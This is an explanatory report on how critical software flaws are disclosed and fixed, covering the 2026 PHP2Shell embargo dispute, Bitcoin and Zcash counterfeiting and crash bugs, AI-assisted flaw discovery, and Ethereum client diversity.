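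At 07:41 UTC the next morning, the software company Chainguard published PHP builds with the fix. The PHP team released its own versions at 13:40 UTC, according to a statement from ENISA quoted in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, had prepared installable packages after the date moved. Daniel Scherzer, a developer at the Foundation, pushed the changes at 6:30 a.m. on four hours of sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026).

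### The dispute over Chainguard

*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) summarises a post in which Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release. Lorenc wrote that one of the original researchers told Chainguard on 16 October that something was coming in PHP. He said the company found the same flaw that night with its own tools and a leading AI model, using a basic prompt that asked for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. The next day it received the full details and helped test the fixes.

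Lorenc says that by the night of 20 October several other security companies in the group had confirmed seeing exploits in use. After a video call with several researchers, he decided to release the fixed builds to everyone, not only customers, and he says he notified the group immediately. His reasons were that the flaw had taken little effort to find and exploit, that much was already public, and that there was evidence of attacks. He argued that disclosure guidelines allow an early release once attackers are using a flaw, and apologised to the maintainers for adding to their stress.

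Nils Adermann, a member of the PHP Foundation's board, replied that the central claim was false. "There were no confirmed exploits," he wrote, only people probing and trying. He also said that the group had repeatedly reviewed the embargo as news came in, and that Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team. This conflicts with Lorenc's statement that he told the group, though both could be right if Lorenc told other companies and not the PHP team, or told everyone only after he had decided. Barnes notes that neither man says exactly who was told or when.

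Adermann has the better evidence on the attacks. The PHP team knew of no working exploit in attackers' hands when it released the fix. Two days later, dozens of experts told the reporter Jonathan Greig that none of the attempted attacks had succeeded. Failed probes would not count as active exploitation under the EU's reporting rule.

Barnes sides with the Foundation, arguing that if probing can end an embargo, no embargo can last, because someone is always probing. That is true of common mistakes, which automated scanners look for everywhere. A probe that fits one unpublished flaw is different, because its sender has probably learned something about the flaw. Such probes were a good reason to hurry, but the PHP team had already moved its release forward, and Chainguard's decision gained only about six more hours.

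In those hours, people who used Chainguard's builds could protect themselves. Everyone else depended on distributors who weren't ready, and an attacker could compare the fixed build with an older one to see what had changed. Since nobody has confirmed a successful attack in that time, both the benefit and the harm were probably small. The effect on the next embargo may be larger, because being first with a fix is good for business, and a company that waits for the agreed hour now has to consider that a competitor may release its fix early.

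Lorenc's evidence about rediscovery is more important than his evidence about attacks. Chainguard found the flaw in one night from a vague tip, but the company knew from the tip which program to search and that something serious was there. This shows how little a hint has to contain, but it is much weaker evidence of how soon someone without one would have found the flaw.

### Attacks and damage

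Amazon reported on 22 October that it had seen attempts to exploit the flaws as early as 17 October, four days before the fix and three days before the CVE numbers leaked. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, also reported other researchers' doubts. The security company Sophos announced a successful attack, then retracted the claim and said it had seen only a few failed attempts. Google's John Hultquist had no evidence of widespread successful attacks but thought limited exploitation might already have begun. Many experts said most of the published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

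Two other companies used decoy servers to record the start of the attacks. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates the first request that looked like an attack to about 16 hours before the fix. Its decoys could record attempts, but attackers could not take them over. GreyNoise, which monitors hostile internet traffic, ran real vulnerable servers as well as decoys. The counts in its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) run to 28 October.

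| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | A researcher tells Chainguard that something is coming in PHP, and Chainguard finds the flaw |
| 17 October | Chainguard receives the full details; Amazon records the earliest attempt |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers circulate online |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes its video by mistake |
| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq's decoys receive the first request that looks like an attack |
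| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes fixed builds |
| 21 October, 08:36 | GreyNoise records its earliest related activity |
| 21 October, 13:40 | PHP releases the fix |
| 28 October, 05:14 | An attacker takes over one of GreyNoise's test servers |

OffSeq recorded its first suspicious request about two hours after Calif's video, and GreyNoise recorded its first 55 minutes after Chainguard's builds. The timing is consistent with each leak drawing attackers, but several leaks came so close together that their effects can't be separated.

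The attempt on 17 October came before all the public leaks. An attacker may have found the flaw independently. Word may also have spread from the group that knew, which was growing that week, or one of its members may have been testing servers on the internet. Amazon may also have matched an unrelated request to the flaw after the fact. Independent discovery would be the worst of these for embargoes in general, but nothing published so far shows which explanation is right. OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did, which Constantin reported on the day of the release, is still plausible, because Calif had reported the main flaw more than nine weeks before the earliest attempt Amazon identified.

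Mass exploitation attempts began shortly after the fix came out. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, put the attempts in the millions by the next day. GreyNoise counted 209,276 attempts against its sensors by 28 October, from 414 addresses. It confirmed two takeovers of its vulnerable servers, both by one attacker on 28 October. At least one attacker therefore had a reliable exploit a week after the fix, but very few of those trying did.

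On 26 October, CISA added both flaws to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited. Two days later, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromising 24 firewalls and breaching a network linked to the US government. By the end of the month, exploitation had been confirmed but mass attacks had not (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). PHP Architect reported that governments across Europe had begun taking servers offline as a precaution.

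On 3 December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether "Black October" had been a real emergency or an overreaction to PHP2Shell and other flaws found with AI. The low damage doesn't settle the question, because it could mean either that the flaws were hard to exploit outside a laboratory or that the alarm led administrators to patch in time. The record supports telling everyone to update within days, since an attacker had a working exploit within a week, but predictions of immediate mass takeovers were wrong.

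### Sites on old versions

PHP released fixed versions of its four most recent branches, 8.2 to 8.5. OffSeq lists every version since 5.4.0, released in 2012, as affected. It lists backports (fixes adapted to older versions) for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, but only as source code that someone has to build and install. It lists no backports for versions before 7.4.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. PHP's developers said there were no complete mitigations, according to Barnes (2026), in *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, so owners could not fully protect these servers by disabling a feature. An owner could upgrade and risk breaking the website, rely on a hosting company or distributor to backport the fix, take the site offline, or leave it vulnerable. The attack counts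 don't separate old versions from new ones, so they don't show how these sites fared.

Even up-to-date sites had to update again. On 19 November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws that could allow a takeover, one of which existed because the October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Another flaw had become public on 23 October, two days after the first release, and users waited almost four weeks for its fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*).

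### OpenAI's five stages

On the day of the release, OpenAI proposed a standard process for handling critical flaws in widely used software, based on its experience with PHP. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the five stages of the process. The PHP disclosure is a first test of each stage.

1. **Confirm and fix.** Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, assess its impact, and build and test a fix. They also use the strongest AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws. This is the stage that PHP had failed to get through since 2024, and it took most of the ten weeks once the danger was clear. The November repairs show that the search for gaps in the fix either wasn't thorough or wasn't good enough.
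2. **Give some affected organisations a head start.** A distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, a hosting company might test a temporary protection, and a security company might write rules that block attacks. OpenAI says that Cloudflare, Wiz and others helped to prepare protections for PHP ahead of the disclosure. Even so, distributors were still packaging the fix two days before the planned date.
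3. **Bring in governments.** For PHP, OpenAI and its partners brought in CISA, partners abroad and two White House bodies, the Super Intelligence Force and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Some European governments still took servers offline, so either the warning had not reached the people who ran them or it had not given them a quick way to patch.
4. **Widen the circle.** Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators. Close to 100 companies were working to PHP's embargo by the end, and it broke in that last week.
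5. **Publish guidance and keep helping.** This begins when the fix ships and lasts while operators install it. Millions of attempted attacks came in this period, and owners of the oldest versions had no fix to install.

A drawback of this order is that governments hear about an unfixed flaw before many of the people who would have to install the fix. Critics of the EU's reporting rule object that spy agencies might use the flaws themselves. That objection is stronger here, because OpenAI's third stage covers flaws that perhaps no attacker has found.

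Under the plan, who hears early depends on whether an organisation has a role in protecting others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Comparable organisations should get the same treatment, and the maintainers make the final decision. Each participant receives only what its job requires, such as a working exploit or signs of an attack to look for in network logs.

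Chainguard clearly has a protective role, since it supplies software to others. It needs little time, because it published fixed builds four days after it received the details, so by that test it could have been told near the end of the embargo. The dispute is about whether it could handle the information, and nobody can apply that test reliably in advance. A company shows that it will keep embargoes by having kept several before. Calif, as the finder, would have passed the test, but it still published its video by mistake.

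Giving the earliest notice to the organisations that need the most time also makes secrecy harder, because they must keep the secret longest. The risk of a leak also grows quickly with the number of participants. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking during the embargo (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak among *n* participants would be 1 − 0.99^*n*, or about 10 percent for 10 participants and 63 percent for 100. OpenAI acknowledges that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", and Chainguard's night of searching on 16 October is the best example so far.

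Under OpenAI's plan, teams would reconsider the disclosure date if attackers are using the flaw, news of it leaks, a public patch reveals it, or a stalled repair raises the risk to users. PHP had reserved the right in its announcement to release early in roughly the first two cases. The plan would not have settled the argument with Chainguard, because "using the flaw" can mean a failed probe to one company and a successful takeover to another. A group could avoid much of this disagreement by writing down, before the embargo starts, what counts as exploitation, who confirms it, and that nobody publishes until the maintainers have replied or a few hours have passed.

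PHP's repair was stalled from 2024 to August 2026. Its developers suspected a problem, couldn't prove how severe it was, and put it aside. The plan doesn't help in such cases, because it starts only once somebody knows that a flaw is critical. A strong model could have tested the suspicion with far less effort in 2026 than in 2024, and other projects' old lists of unresolved worries are probably a good place to use one.

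OpenAI has left open how long embargoes should last, how to weigh wide notice against the risk of leaks, how to fix versions that no longer get updates, and whether operators who have lost access to their own machines may use a flaw to patch them. It expects similar findings to "increase sharply in the coming months". PHP's response occupied the Foundation's whole security staff for ten weeks. Lorenc says that Chainguard is already working through hundreds of disclosures a day, so a process that needs this much coordination can handle only a few of the most serious flaws.

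### What money and maintainers made possible

In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, published a week before the release, Daubois (2026) asked companies that depend on PHP to sponsor its Foundation. He did not mention the flaws. He described the security team as a small group of volunteers and contractors and warned that the risk of attacks would grow without more money. After the release, the Foundation repeated the appeal and wrote that several people could not have worked on the fix full time without its funding.

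The Foundation benefits from that conclusion, but its account of the staffing supports it. It set up a second security team in May 2026, hired Daubois in July and Scherzer in September, and gave another developer, Volker Dusch, a post working on AI and security. The team fixed the flaw in ten weeks, after a smaller and busier group had failed to. Money wasn't the only reason. By August the team also had proof that the flaw was critical, which made it much easier to agree that something had to ship.

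If PHP had been an abandoned project, Calif could have found the flaw just as quickly but would have had nobody to report it to. OpenAI's plan gives the maintainers the final say on who learns of a flaw early, so without maintainers, OpenAI, Calif and Wiz would have had to choose which companies to protect first, and some of those companies are their customers or competitors. Nobody would have had the authority to choose between the imperfect repairs, so each large distributor would probably have picked its own, leaving several versions of PHP that broke different websites.

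Users would also have had no official release to install. When Chainguard and the PHP team disagreed about the date, everyone at least knew whose decision it was.

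## How have flaws in Bitcoin and Zcash been disclosed?

Most people who run a Bitcoin node have to install fixes themselves, whereas many website owners could leave PHP's fix to a hosting company. The developers of Bitcoin Core, the program that most nodes run, deliberately left out automatic updates. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *The Core Issue*, this protects users against the developers, since anyone who could push a security fix to every node could also push a change to Bitcoin's rules.

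A fix has to reach both miners and node operators. Miners spend computing power to produce new blocks, and nodes follow whichever valid chain has the most computing power behind it. Once miners with more than half of that power reject a bad block, their chain will outgrow any chain that contains it. Most miners belong to pools, which combine their power and share the rewards, so developers can reach miners with a large share of the power through a few private messages. Node operators include exchanges, shops and hobbyists worldwide, and nobody has a list of them. Only a public warning reaches them all, and attackers can read it at the same time. Attackers can also see who has not upgraded, because nodes send their version number to the nodes they connect to.

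### The overflow of August 2010

On 15 August 2010, somebody created about 184 billion bitcoins in a single transaction, in a system designed never to have more than 21 million. The cause was an overflow, an error in which a number grows too large for the space a program sets aside for it. Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, released a patched version within hours, and miners who installed it began building a new chain from the last good block. By the next day their chain had overtaken the one with the false coins, and nodes switched to it, which removed those coins from the record.

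Nobody had to decide what to tell the public, because anyone could see the false coins. The repair also depended on conditions that no longer exist. The network was tiny, users trusted Nakamoto, and little business depended on the blocks that miners abandoned. A payment in an abandoned block can disappear, so abandoning blocks today would hurt anyone who had already handed over goods or money in return.

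### Half the truth in September 2018

Eight years later, the developers learned of a flaw, CVE-2018-17144, apparently before any attacker had used it. At 14:57 UTC on 17 September 2018, an anonymous reporter, a Bitcoin Cash developer who used the name awemany, wrote to developers of Bitcoin Core and of two programs for the rival currency Bitcoin Cash. He described a way for a miner to crash other people's nodes. Less than three hours later Matt Corallo, a Bitcoin Core developer who had seen the report, realised that the same flaw would let a miner spend the same coins twice and so create new ones.

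According to Bitcoin Core's *Full disclosure* (2018), Corallo then tried to reach the head of Slush Pool, a large mining pool, and at 20:30 gave the pool the patch and told it only about the crash. The pool had upgraded 18 minutes later. The developers published the patch at 21:57, and a finished release was ready the next evening, about 30 hours after the report. Banners on two popular Bitcoin forums urged people to upgrade. Every public notice at this stage mentioned the crash but not that the flaw could also be used to create new coins.

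The developers said they disclosed only the crash at first to get people to upgrade quickly and to give them time before the full issue became public. One patch fixed both problems, so users who upgraded to avoid a crash were also protected from the worse one. A miner would gain little by crashing strangers' nodes, but could have created new coins and sold them.

The flaw's full effect stayed secret for less than three days after the patch appeared. Bitcoin Optech, which publishes technical newsletters for Bitcoin businesses, recounts in *CVE-2018-17144* that several developers worked it out by reading the patch. On 20 September somebody described it on a public forum. They quickly retracted the post, but the claim spread, and Bitcoin Core's developers published the full details that day. At 19:50 another developer, David Jaenson, had reported finding the flaw independently.

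By then the developers believed that miners with over half of the network's computing power had upgraded, and they knew of no attempt to use the flaw. Brave New Coin's *Crisis averted* reports a faster upgrade, with most miners installing the release within 12 hours. Bitcoin Optech (2018) advised anyone who could not upgrade to wait for 30 further blocks, about five hours, before trusting a payment, so that someone would have time to notice an attack and raise the alarm.

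After the full disclosure, somebody used the flaw on Bitcoin's test network, where the coins have no value. The oldest affected nodes crashed, and newer unpatched ones accepted a transaction that spent the same money twice. Miners eventually built a longer valid chain, as miners had in 2010, but this time those nodes could not undo the false transaction and stayed on the wrong chain until their owners stepped in. On the main network, upgraded miners would therefore have protected the currency, but not the people who had ignored the warning to upgrade.

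awemany afterwards published an angry account. CryptoSlate reports that he traced the flaw to a change Corallo had proposed in 2016, which saved 600 microseconds in checking a block, and called it "one of the most catastrophic bugs in Bitcoin ever". Brave New Coin adds that he attacked the attitudes of Bitcoin Core's developers. He worked on a competing currency, so he had reasons to be harsh, but he had a point about the trade. The developers had removed a check they thought redundant, in the part of the program where a mistake costs most, to gain less than a thousandth of a second.

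The two sides also disagreed about credit. According to Bitcoin Core's timeline, awemany reported only a crash. sickpig, a Bitcoin Unlimited developer who had received the report, agreed in *On the initial notice of CVE-2018-17144* (2018) that the email did not mention new coins, but wrote that awemany could prove he had known before sending it that the flaw could create them. If so, awemany also disclosed only part of the flaw, to the people who had to judge how urgent the fix was. Bitcoin Core's developers had protected themselves against this kind of argument. At 19:29 on the first day, Greg Maxwell had timestamped the hash of a test that demonstrated the worse flaw, the same technique Anthropic now uses in its public ledger.

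### Eleven months of silence at Zcash

When Bitcoin's developers withheld part of a flaw for three days, four people at the company behind Zcash had already kept another flaw entirely secret for more than six months. Zcash is a cryptocurrency that can hide who pays whom and how much. Hidden coins sit in a shielded pool, and each payment from or within the pool includes a zero-knowledge proof that the payment is valid. A flaw in the proof system can let a forger create coins that nobody can tell from real ones.

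Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company, found such a flaw on 1 March 2018. He was preparing a conference talk for the next day, according to Hackett (2019), *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*. He told a colleague, Sean Bowe, and the two briefed the chief executive, Zooko Wilcox, and the chief technology officer, Nathan Wilcox. Nobody else, including the company's own engineers, is known to have learned of the flaw before it was repaired.

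Electric Coin Company's own history, *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* (2019), describes the two options they considered. Gabizon proposed an emergency hard fork. Bowe proposed hiding the fix in Sapling, an already scheduled upgrade that could replace the faulty proof system among its other changes. An emergency fork would have closed the hole sooner, but every capable cryptographer would then have known where to look. They chose Bowe's plan, and Sapling went live on 28 October 2018, 241 days after the discovery.

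In the meantime, the company made an attack harder by deleting a large file that it had put online after Zcash's launch and that contained information a forger needed. It said the file had gone missing by accident, which it calls a "cover story" in its own account. This false public statement went further than Bitcoin Core's developers did in September.

The company then warned other projects that used the same proof system. It calculated that telling two of them, Horizen and Komodo, would cover more than two-thirds of the money at risk. On 13 November it told them how serious the flaw was and how to remove it, and agreed to publish within 90 days, but it withheld the details even when Horizen asked for them. Smaller projects learned of the flaw when it was made public on 5 February 2019, 100 days after Zcash itself was safe. The company thought each extra warning would add more risk than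 it removed. That is probably right for the total amount of money, but users of the small projects had no say in the decision.

The company could not prove that nobody had forged coins, though the evidence makes forgery unlikely. Anyone can see how many coins enter and leave the pool, so its total is public. Suppose honest users have put in 1,000 coins and taken out 600, so 400 should remain. If a forger creates 300 coins and withdraws them, the public total falls to 100. It is still positive, so nothing looks wrong until the honest users try to withdraw their last 300 coins. A positive total therefore rules out only very large withdrawals of forged coins. The company also searched the chain for traces that an attack might have left and found none. It argued that few people had the skill to exploit the flaw, and that years of expert review had missed it.

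### Bitcoin Core writes down its rules

Bitcoin Core had no written disclosure policy until July 2024. Poinsot (2024), in *Bitcoin Core Security Disclosure Policy*, announced one on behalf of six developers and acknowledged that the project had "historically done a poor job" of publishing its serious bugs, so many users believed that Bitcoin Core never had any. The developers called this belief false and dangerous. People who think a program has no flaws see no reason to replace an old version. Eric Voskuil, who develops alternative Bitcoin software, replied that the same belief had done material harm to other projects. The project published a long backlog of flaws only after it announced the policy, including one fixed in May 2019 that could stall a node for hours.

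Under the policy, the wait depends on severity:

- Details of low-severity flaws appear two weeks after a major version with the fix.
- Details of medium and high-severity flaws appear two weeks after the last affected version reaches the end of its support, roughly a year after the fix first ships.
- Critical flaws, such as the creation of coins, have no fixed schedule.

Bitcoin Core's developers announce how many flaws they will describe, and how severe these are, two weeks before publishing the details. In October 2025 they announced five low-severity advisories. *Public disclosure of 4 Bitcoin Core security advisories* (Poinsot, 2025) describes only four, because the team had since raised the fifth to medium severity. That postponed its publication from two weeks after the release to the end of support for the affected versions.

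Bitcoin Core's year-long wait is far longer than the 90 days that were normal elsewhere, partly because it has a different purpose. Project Zero's deadline starts with the report and is meant to hurry the vendor. Bitcoin Core's developers set their own wait to give users time to upgrade, since nodes don't update automatically and may run untouched for a long time. Bitcoin Magazine argues that publishing before most users have upgraded gives attackers both the "target list" and the "weapon".

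One Bitcoin Core flaw was recently made public 549 days after it was privately reported. On 2 November 2024, Cory Fields, who had anonymously reported the Bitcoin Cash flaw in 2018, told Bitcoin Core's developers that a miner could crash other nodes with a specially made block. Bitcoin Optech (2026) dates the flaw to the version released in March 2017. Four days after the report, Pieter Wuille proposed a fix titled "Improve parallel script validation error debug logging", a title chosen to avoid attention, according to The Block's *Bitcoin Core quietly patched high severity memory bug months before public disclosure* (2026). The fix reached users in version 29.0 in April 2025. Goegge (2026) disclosed the flaw on 5 May 2026 in *Public disclosure of one high severity Bitcoin Core advisory (CVE-2024-52911)*.

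When the flaw was published after a year of silence, many operators had still not upgraded. The Block put the share of vulnerable nodes at about 43 percent, and *Easily Explaining Bitcoin Core’s Memory Bug*, a newsletter post, put it at just over 32 percent. The developers supported version 28 until 19 April 2026 but never added the fix to it, so operators who installed every version 28 update were vulnerable throughout and had no way of knowing. The vulnerable nodes probably stayed safe because a miner attacking them would have had to spend real computing power on an invalid block and get no reward for it.

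### What a covert fix costs

Bitcoin Magazine describes how a small security team writes and tests a fix in private, then submits it for normal public review under a description that disguises its purpose, such as a code cleanup or a speed improvement. The code has to be public before a release because users insist on checking it, and an honest description could alert attackers to the flaw before anyone could install a fixed version. The magazine makes a strong case, since Bitcoin has no automatic updates, but admits that critics may find the practice paternalistic and may object to how much power it gives a few developers.

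A false description of a security fix leads reviewers, who are the project's main defence against bad code, to look for the wrong kind of mistake. The practice also gets a project used to harmless-looking changes whose authors will not say what they are for, and somebody trying to smuggle in a flaw would present it the same way. At least one other person on the security team has to know the change's real purpose and review it with that in mind.

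Silent patches also put users who upgrade slowly at risk, because they see no reason to hurry. In 2020, some Ethereum operators who had skipped a silently patched version ended up on the wrong side of a chain split. Bitcoin miners upgraded quickly in 2018, which suggests that people do act on an honest warning, although that case was unusually urgent and miners have far more at stake than hobbyists who run nodes.

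The three deceptions were not equally bad. In September 2018 Bitcoin's developers gave users a true and sufficient reason to upgrade, and withheld the flaw's more profitable effect for a few days. For 18 months, Wuille's label gave users no reason to upgrade. Zcash's company told the public something false, though it later explained what it had done in unusual detail, down to the USB stick in a safe deposit box. The 2018 notice is the best model where a flaw has a lesser effect that developers can announce. For the many flaws without one, a short notice that an important fix is coming, like the one curl gave in October 2026, gives users more information than silence does, but it also gives attackers some.

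A covert fix also works only while nobody understands the change. The secrecy around the 2018 patch lasted less than three days because the developers had told everyone the patch was important, so people examined it. Fields's flaw stayed hidden for much longer, apparently because nobody had a reason to study a change to a logging message. Attackers with AI models can also check changes that look unimportant.

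### AI reaches Zcash first

Zcash's second counterfeiting flaw was found in 2026, and the response was very different from the response to the first. In April Shielded Labs, an organisation that supports the currency's development, hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby to look for flaws with AI tools. On 29 May, the day after Anthropic released its model Opus 4.8, Hornby used it to review Orchard, Zcash's newest shielded pool, and found a way to create unlimited false coins without detection. The flaw had been there since May 2022. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) adds that Hornby wrote a complete exploit with the model's help and ran it only on a private test network.

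The repair changed Zcash's consensus rules, so an ordinary patch would not have been enough, as *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, a forum account of the response, explains. Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), which led the work, split the repair in two. On 2 June a soft fork disabled all Orchard transactions, and on 3 June a hard fork restored them with corrected code. ZODL's founder, Josh Swihart, said the first step removed the risk "without revealing the full scope of the issue", according to The Block's *ZEC rebounds 42% as ZODL founder details two-step emergency upgrade*. Anyone could see that something was wrong with Orchard, but thieves could not use that knowledge once the soft fork took effect.

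Where a network can do it, switching off the faulty part first is better than disguising the fix. Zcash could do this because it has a separate pool to close and a small, well-organised group of people to contact. The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* reports Swihart's figure that 14 ZODL engineers wrote 82 percent of the code changes for the repair and the replacement pool. In practice, Zcash had something close to an owner that week. Nobody could close part of Bitcoin in four days, and many of its users would consider the ability to do so a worse flaw than most bugs.

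Past forgery is again impossible to rule out. Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely because leading cryptographers had missed the flaw in years of examining Orchard, and because Hornby combined rare skill with the newest AI tools. The company made much the same argument in 2019. The argument is somewhat convincing for the years before such tools existed, but less so for the last months before the repair, when other people also had good models. Hornby found the flaw a day after a model's release, so another expert may have been able to find it with the previous model.

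At the end of July Zcash opened a replacement pool, Ironwood, whose developers formally verified its code, proving mathematically that it meets its specification. Coins leaving Orchard are publicly counted, which protects the total supply because no more can come out than users openly put in. The count does not identify false coins, and a reader on the Zcash forum pointed out that a forger could move first, leaving honest owners who move later to bear the loss. Owners who have lost their keys will never move their coins, so a modest forgery could go unnoticed even if everyone else moved theirs.

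### Bitcoin Core shortens the secret

Bitcoin Core's developers changed their disclosure policy on 22 October 2026. *Bitcoin Core Alters Bug Disclosure Policy as AI Audits Surface 4,962 Findings* (2026), a report by the news aggregator AiSeek, describes a new category for "easily discoverable" flaws, such as those somebody could find by giving a language model a simple prompt. If the security team puts a flaw in this category during triage, the developers speed up a release and publish an advisory with it instead of waiting for old versions to be retired.

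A week later the project had patched three flaws that could crash nodes, though holders' coins were never at risk (Daodu 2026, *Bitcoin News*). The first flaw handled under the new category came in November (채 2026, *AI 보안 연구 쏟아지는 거짓 양성*). Project Loupe, an AI scan run by the Bitcoin development group Spiral, had found that an attacker could repeatedly stall a node for more than a dozen seconds at a time. Exchanges and miners run such nodes (Brooks 2026, *Bitcoin Core Fixes Bug That Could Stall Nodes*). The developers rated the flaw medium severity, so under the old rules its details would have stayed secret for about a year. Instead, they published the details along with fixed versions of release lines 30, 31 and 32 (Basis Desk 2026, *Bitcoin Core Fixes Node Stall Flaw Found by Spiral LLM*). Users of version 28 had received neither a fix nor a warning for Fields's flaw.

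| Flaw | Found or reported | Fix in force or released | Full effect public | What users heard before that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, false coins | 15 August 2010, in use | Within hours | At once | Everything |
| Bitcoin, crash and false coins | 17 September 2018 | 18 September 2018 | 20 September 2018 | The crash only |
| Zcash, false coins | 1 March 2018 | 28 October 2018 | 5 February 2019 | Nothing, and a cover story about a file |
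| Bitcoin Core, crash | 2 November 2024 | April 2025 | 5 May 2026 | Nothing |
| Zcash Orchard, false coins | 29 May 2026 | 2 and 3 June 2026 | June 2026 | That Orchard was switched off |
| Bitcoin Core, stalled nodes | 2026, by an AI scan | November 2026 | With the fix | Nothing |

The chance of rediscovery is a reason to disclose easily found flaws sooner. At an invented rate of 0.1 percent a day, the chance that an attacker finds a flaw during a year of secrecy is 1 − e^(−0.365), or about 31 percent. At 2 percent a day, it is more than 99 percent. A year's wait is therefore defensible for a flaw that almost nobody could find, but close to pointless for one that a simple prompt turns up. Publishing is riskier in Bitcoin than in most software, however, because a third or more of nodes may still be unpatched a year later, and each of them is exposed from the day of publication. Earlier disclosure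 therefore makes sense only together with quick fixes for every supported version.

The team can also put a flaw in the wrong category. Attackers may have months to use an easily found flaw if it is put in the slow category, while putting a hard-to-find flaw in the fast category means publishing something that might have stayed hidden until most people had upgraded. A sensible test would be to run several ordinary models on the old code with a vague prompt and see whether they find the flaw, though their failure would be only weak evidence that next month's models would miss it too.

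Developers are also using AI to look for flaws in other Bitcoin software. AiSeek reports that the Bitcoin Red Team, a group of 16 volunteer developers, ran AI models over 390 projects, logged 4,962 findings and rated 85 of them critical. These are the team's own ratings, and models often overrate the severity of flaws. No AI-found flaw in Lightning, a network for fast payments built on top of Bitcoin, is comparably documented. An attacker used a flaw in the firmware of Coldcard, a device that stores Bitcoin keys, to take 594 bitcoins in 25 minutes.

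채 describes Bitcoin Core's maintainers as facing thousands of AI reports, many of them false. For every real flaw, they now also have to estimate how easily someone else using an AI model would find it, before they know how long the fix will take.

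## How are flaws fixed in Ethereum, where several programs must agree?

Most Bitcoin nodes run Bitcoin Core, so a flaw in it affects nearly the whole network. Ethereum, the largest blockchain for smart contracts, spreads that risk over several programs, called clients. Separate teams write them from a shared specification, often in different programming languages. A node runs both an execution client, such as Geth or Nethermind, which processes transactions and runs contracts, and a consensus client, such as Lighthouse or Prysm, which agrees with other nodes on the order of blocks.

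In 2022 Ethereum replaced miners with validators, who vote on blocks and lock up ether, the network's currency, as a stake. A block becomes final once validators with two-thirds of all stake have backed it in two rounds of voting, which normally takes about 15 minutes. Exchanges rely on finality because reversing a final block would cost validators at least a third of all stake.

### What a client's share decides

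If a flaw makes one client accept a block that the others reject, validators using that client vote for one history and the other validators vote for another. The damage depends on the share of the stake held by those using the faulty client.

| Stake on the faulty client | What happens |
|---|---|
| Under one-third | The other clients still have two-thirds of the votes, so correct blocks keep becoming final. |
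| One-third to one-half | Neither side has two-thirds, so nothing becomes final. The correct history has more votes. |
| One-half to two-thirds | Nothing becomes final, and the wrong history has more votes and more blocks. |
| Over two-thirds | The wrong history becomes final. |

If a flaw leads validators to finalise the wrong history, a patch is not enough. Ethereum takes part of the stake of validators who contradict their own votes, so those who helped finalise the wrong history cannot quickly switch to the right one.

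In the middle cases, when blocks stop becoming final, Ethereum gradually shrinks the stake of validators whose votes are missing. If the faulty client has a share *f* of the stake, the correct clients regain two-thirds of the remaining stake once each missing validator is down to (1 − *f*) ÷ (2*f*) of its original stake. At 40 percent that is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, so the missing validators lose a quarter of their stake. At 50 percent they lose half, which takes about three weeks. Validators running correct clients meanwhile lose stake in the same way on the wrong history, so operators have to repair or replace the faulty client long before then.

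If a client runs less than one-third of Ethereum's validators, the network would keep working however serious a flaw in that client was, even if nobody had found it. Client diversity therefore protects the network without any disclosure, which helps when AI finds flaws faster than people can report them. It doesn't protect the operators who chose the faulty client. Each operator has a reason to pick the most popular and best-tested client, which is how one client comes to dominate.

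Diversity also fails when the clients share a mistake. In November 2016 a fault in Geth split the network, and Buterin (2016), in *Security alert [11/24/2016]* reported that developers had found a further fault in Parity, the main alternative at the time. A flaw can also be in something all the clients rely on. On 6 December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that funds much of Ethereum's development, warned people to treat BN254 as insecure. Many zero-knowledge proof systems depend on this elliptic curve. Every client could implement it perfectly and still accept a proof that an attacker forged by breaking the curve. The Foundation said that Ethereum's base network and ordinary wallets were not at risk.

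### Stopping an upgrade in time

Some flaws are in an upgrade's new rules. Constantinople, an upgrade planned for 16 January 2019, would have made certain storage operations cheaper. The security firm ChainSecurity noticed that some existing contracts might be safe only because those operations were expensive.

According to the Ethereum Foundation's (2019) timeline, ChainSecurity privately reported the flaw at 3:09 a.m. Pacific time on 15 January, about 41 hours before the upgrade. Five hours later the Foundation asked the firm to publish its analysis, which it did within two minutes. Developers, researchers and node operators debated the upgrade in chat channels and on a call, and by 12:08 p.m. they had decided to postpone it. Researchers had searched the whole blockchain without finding a vulnerable contract, but they couldn't rule one out in the time left.

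Publishing the flaw carried little risk because no attacker could use it until the new rules took effect. But postponing the upgrade required thousands of operators to act within a day or so, because clients that had the upgrade would switch to the new rules automatically. The operators had to install another version, go back to an older one or change a setting. The upgrade went ahead at the end of February without the dangerous change.

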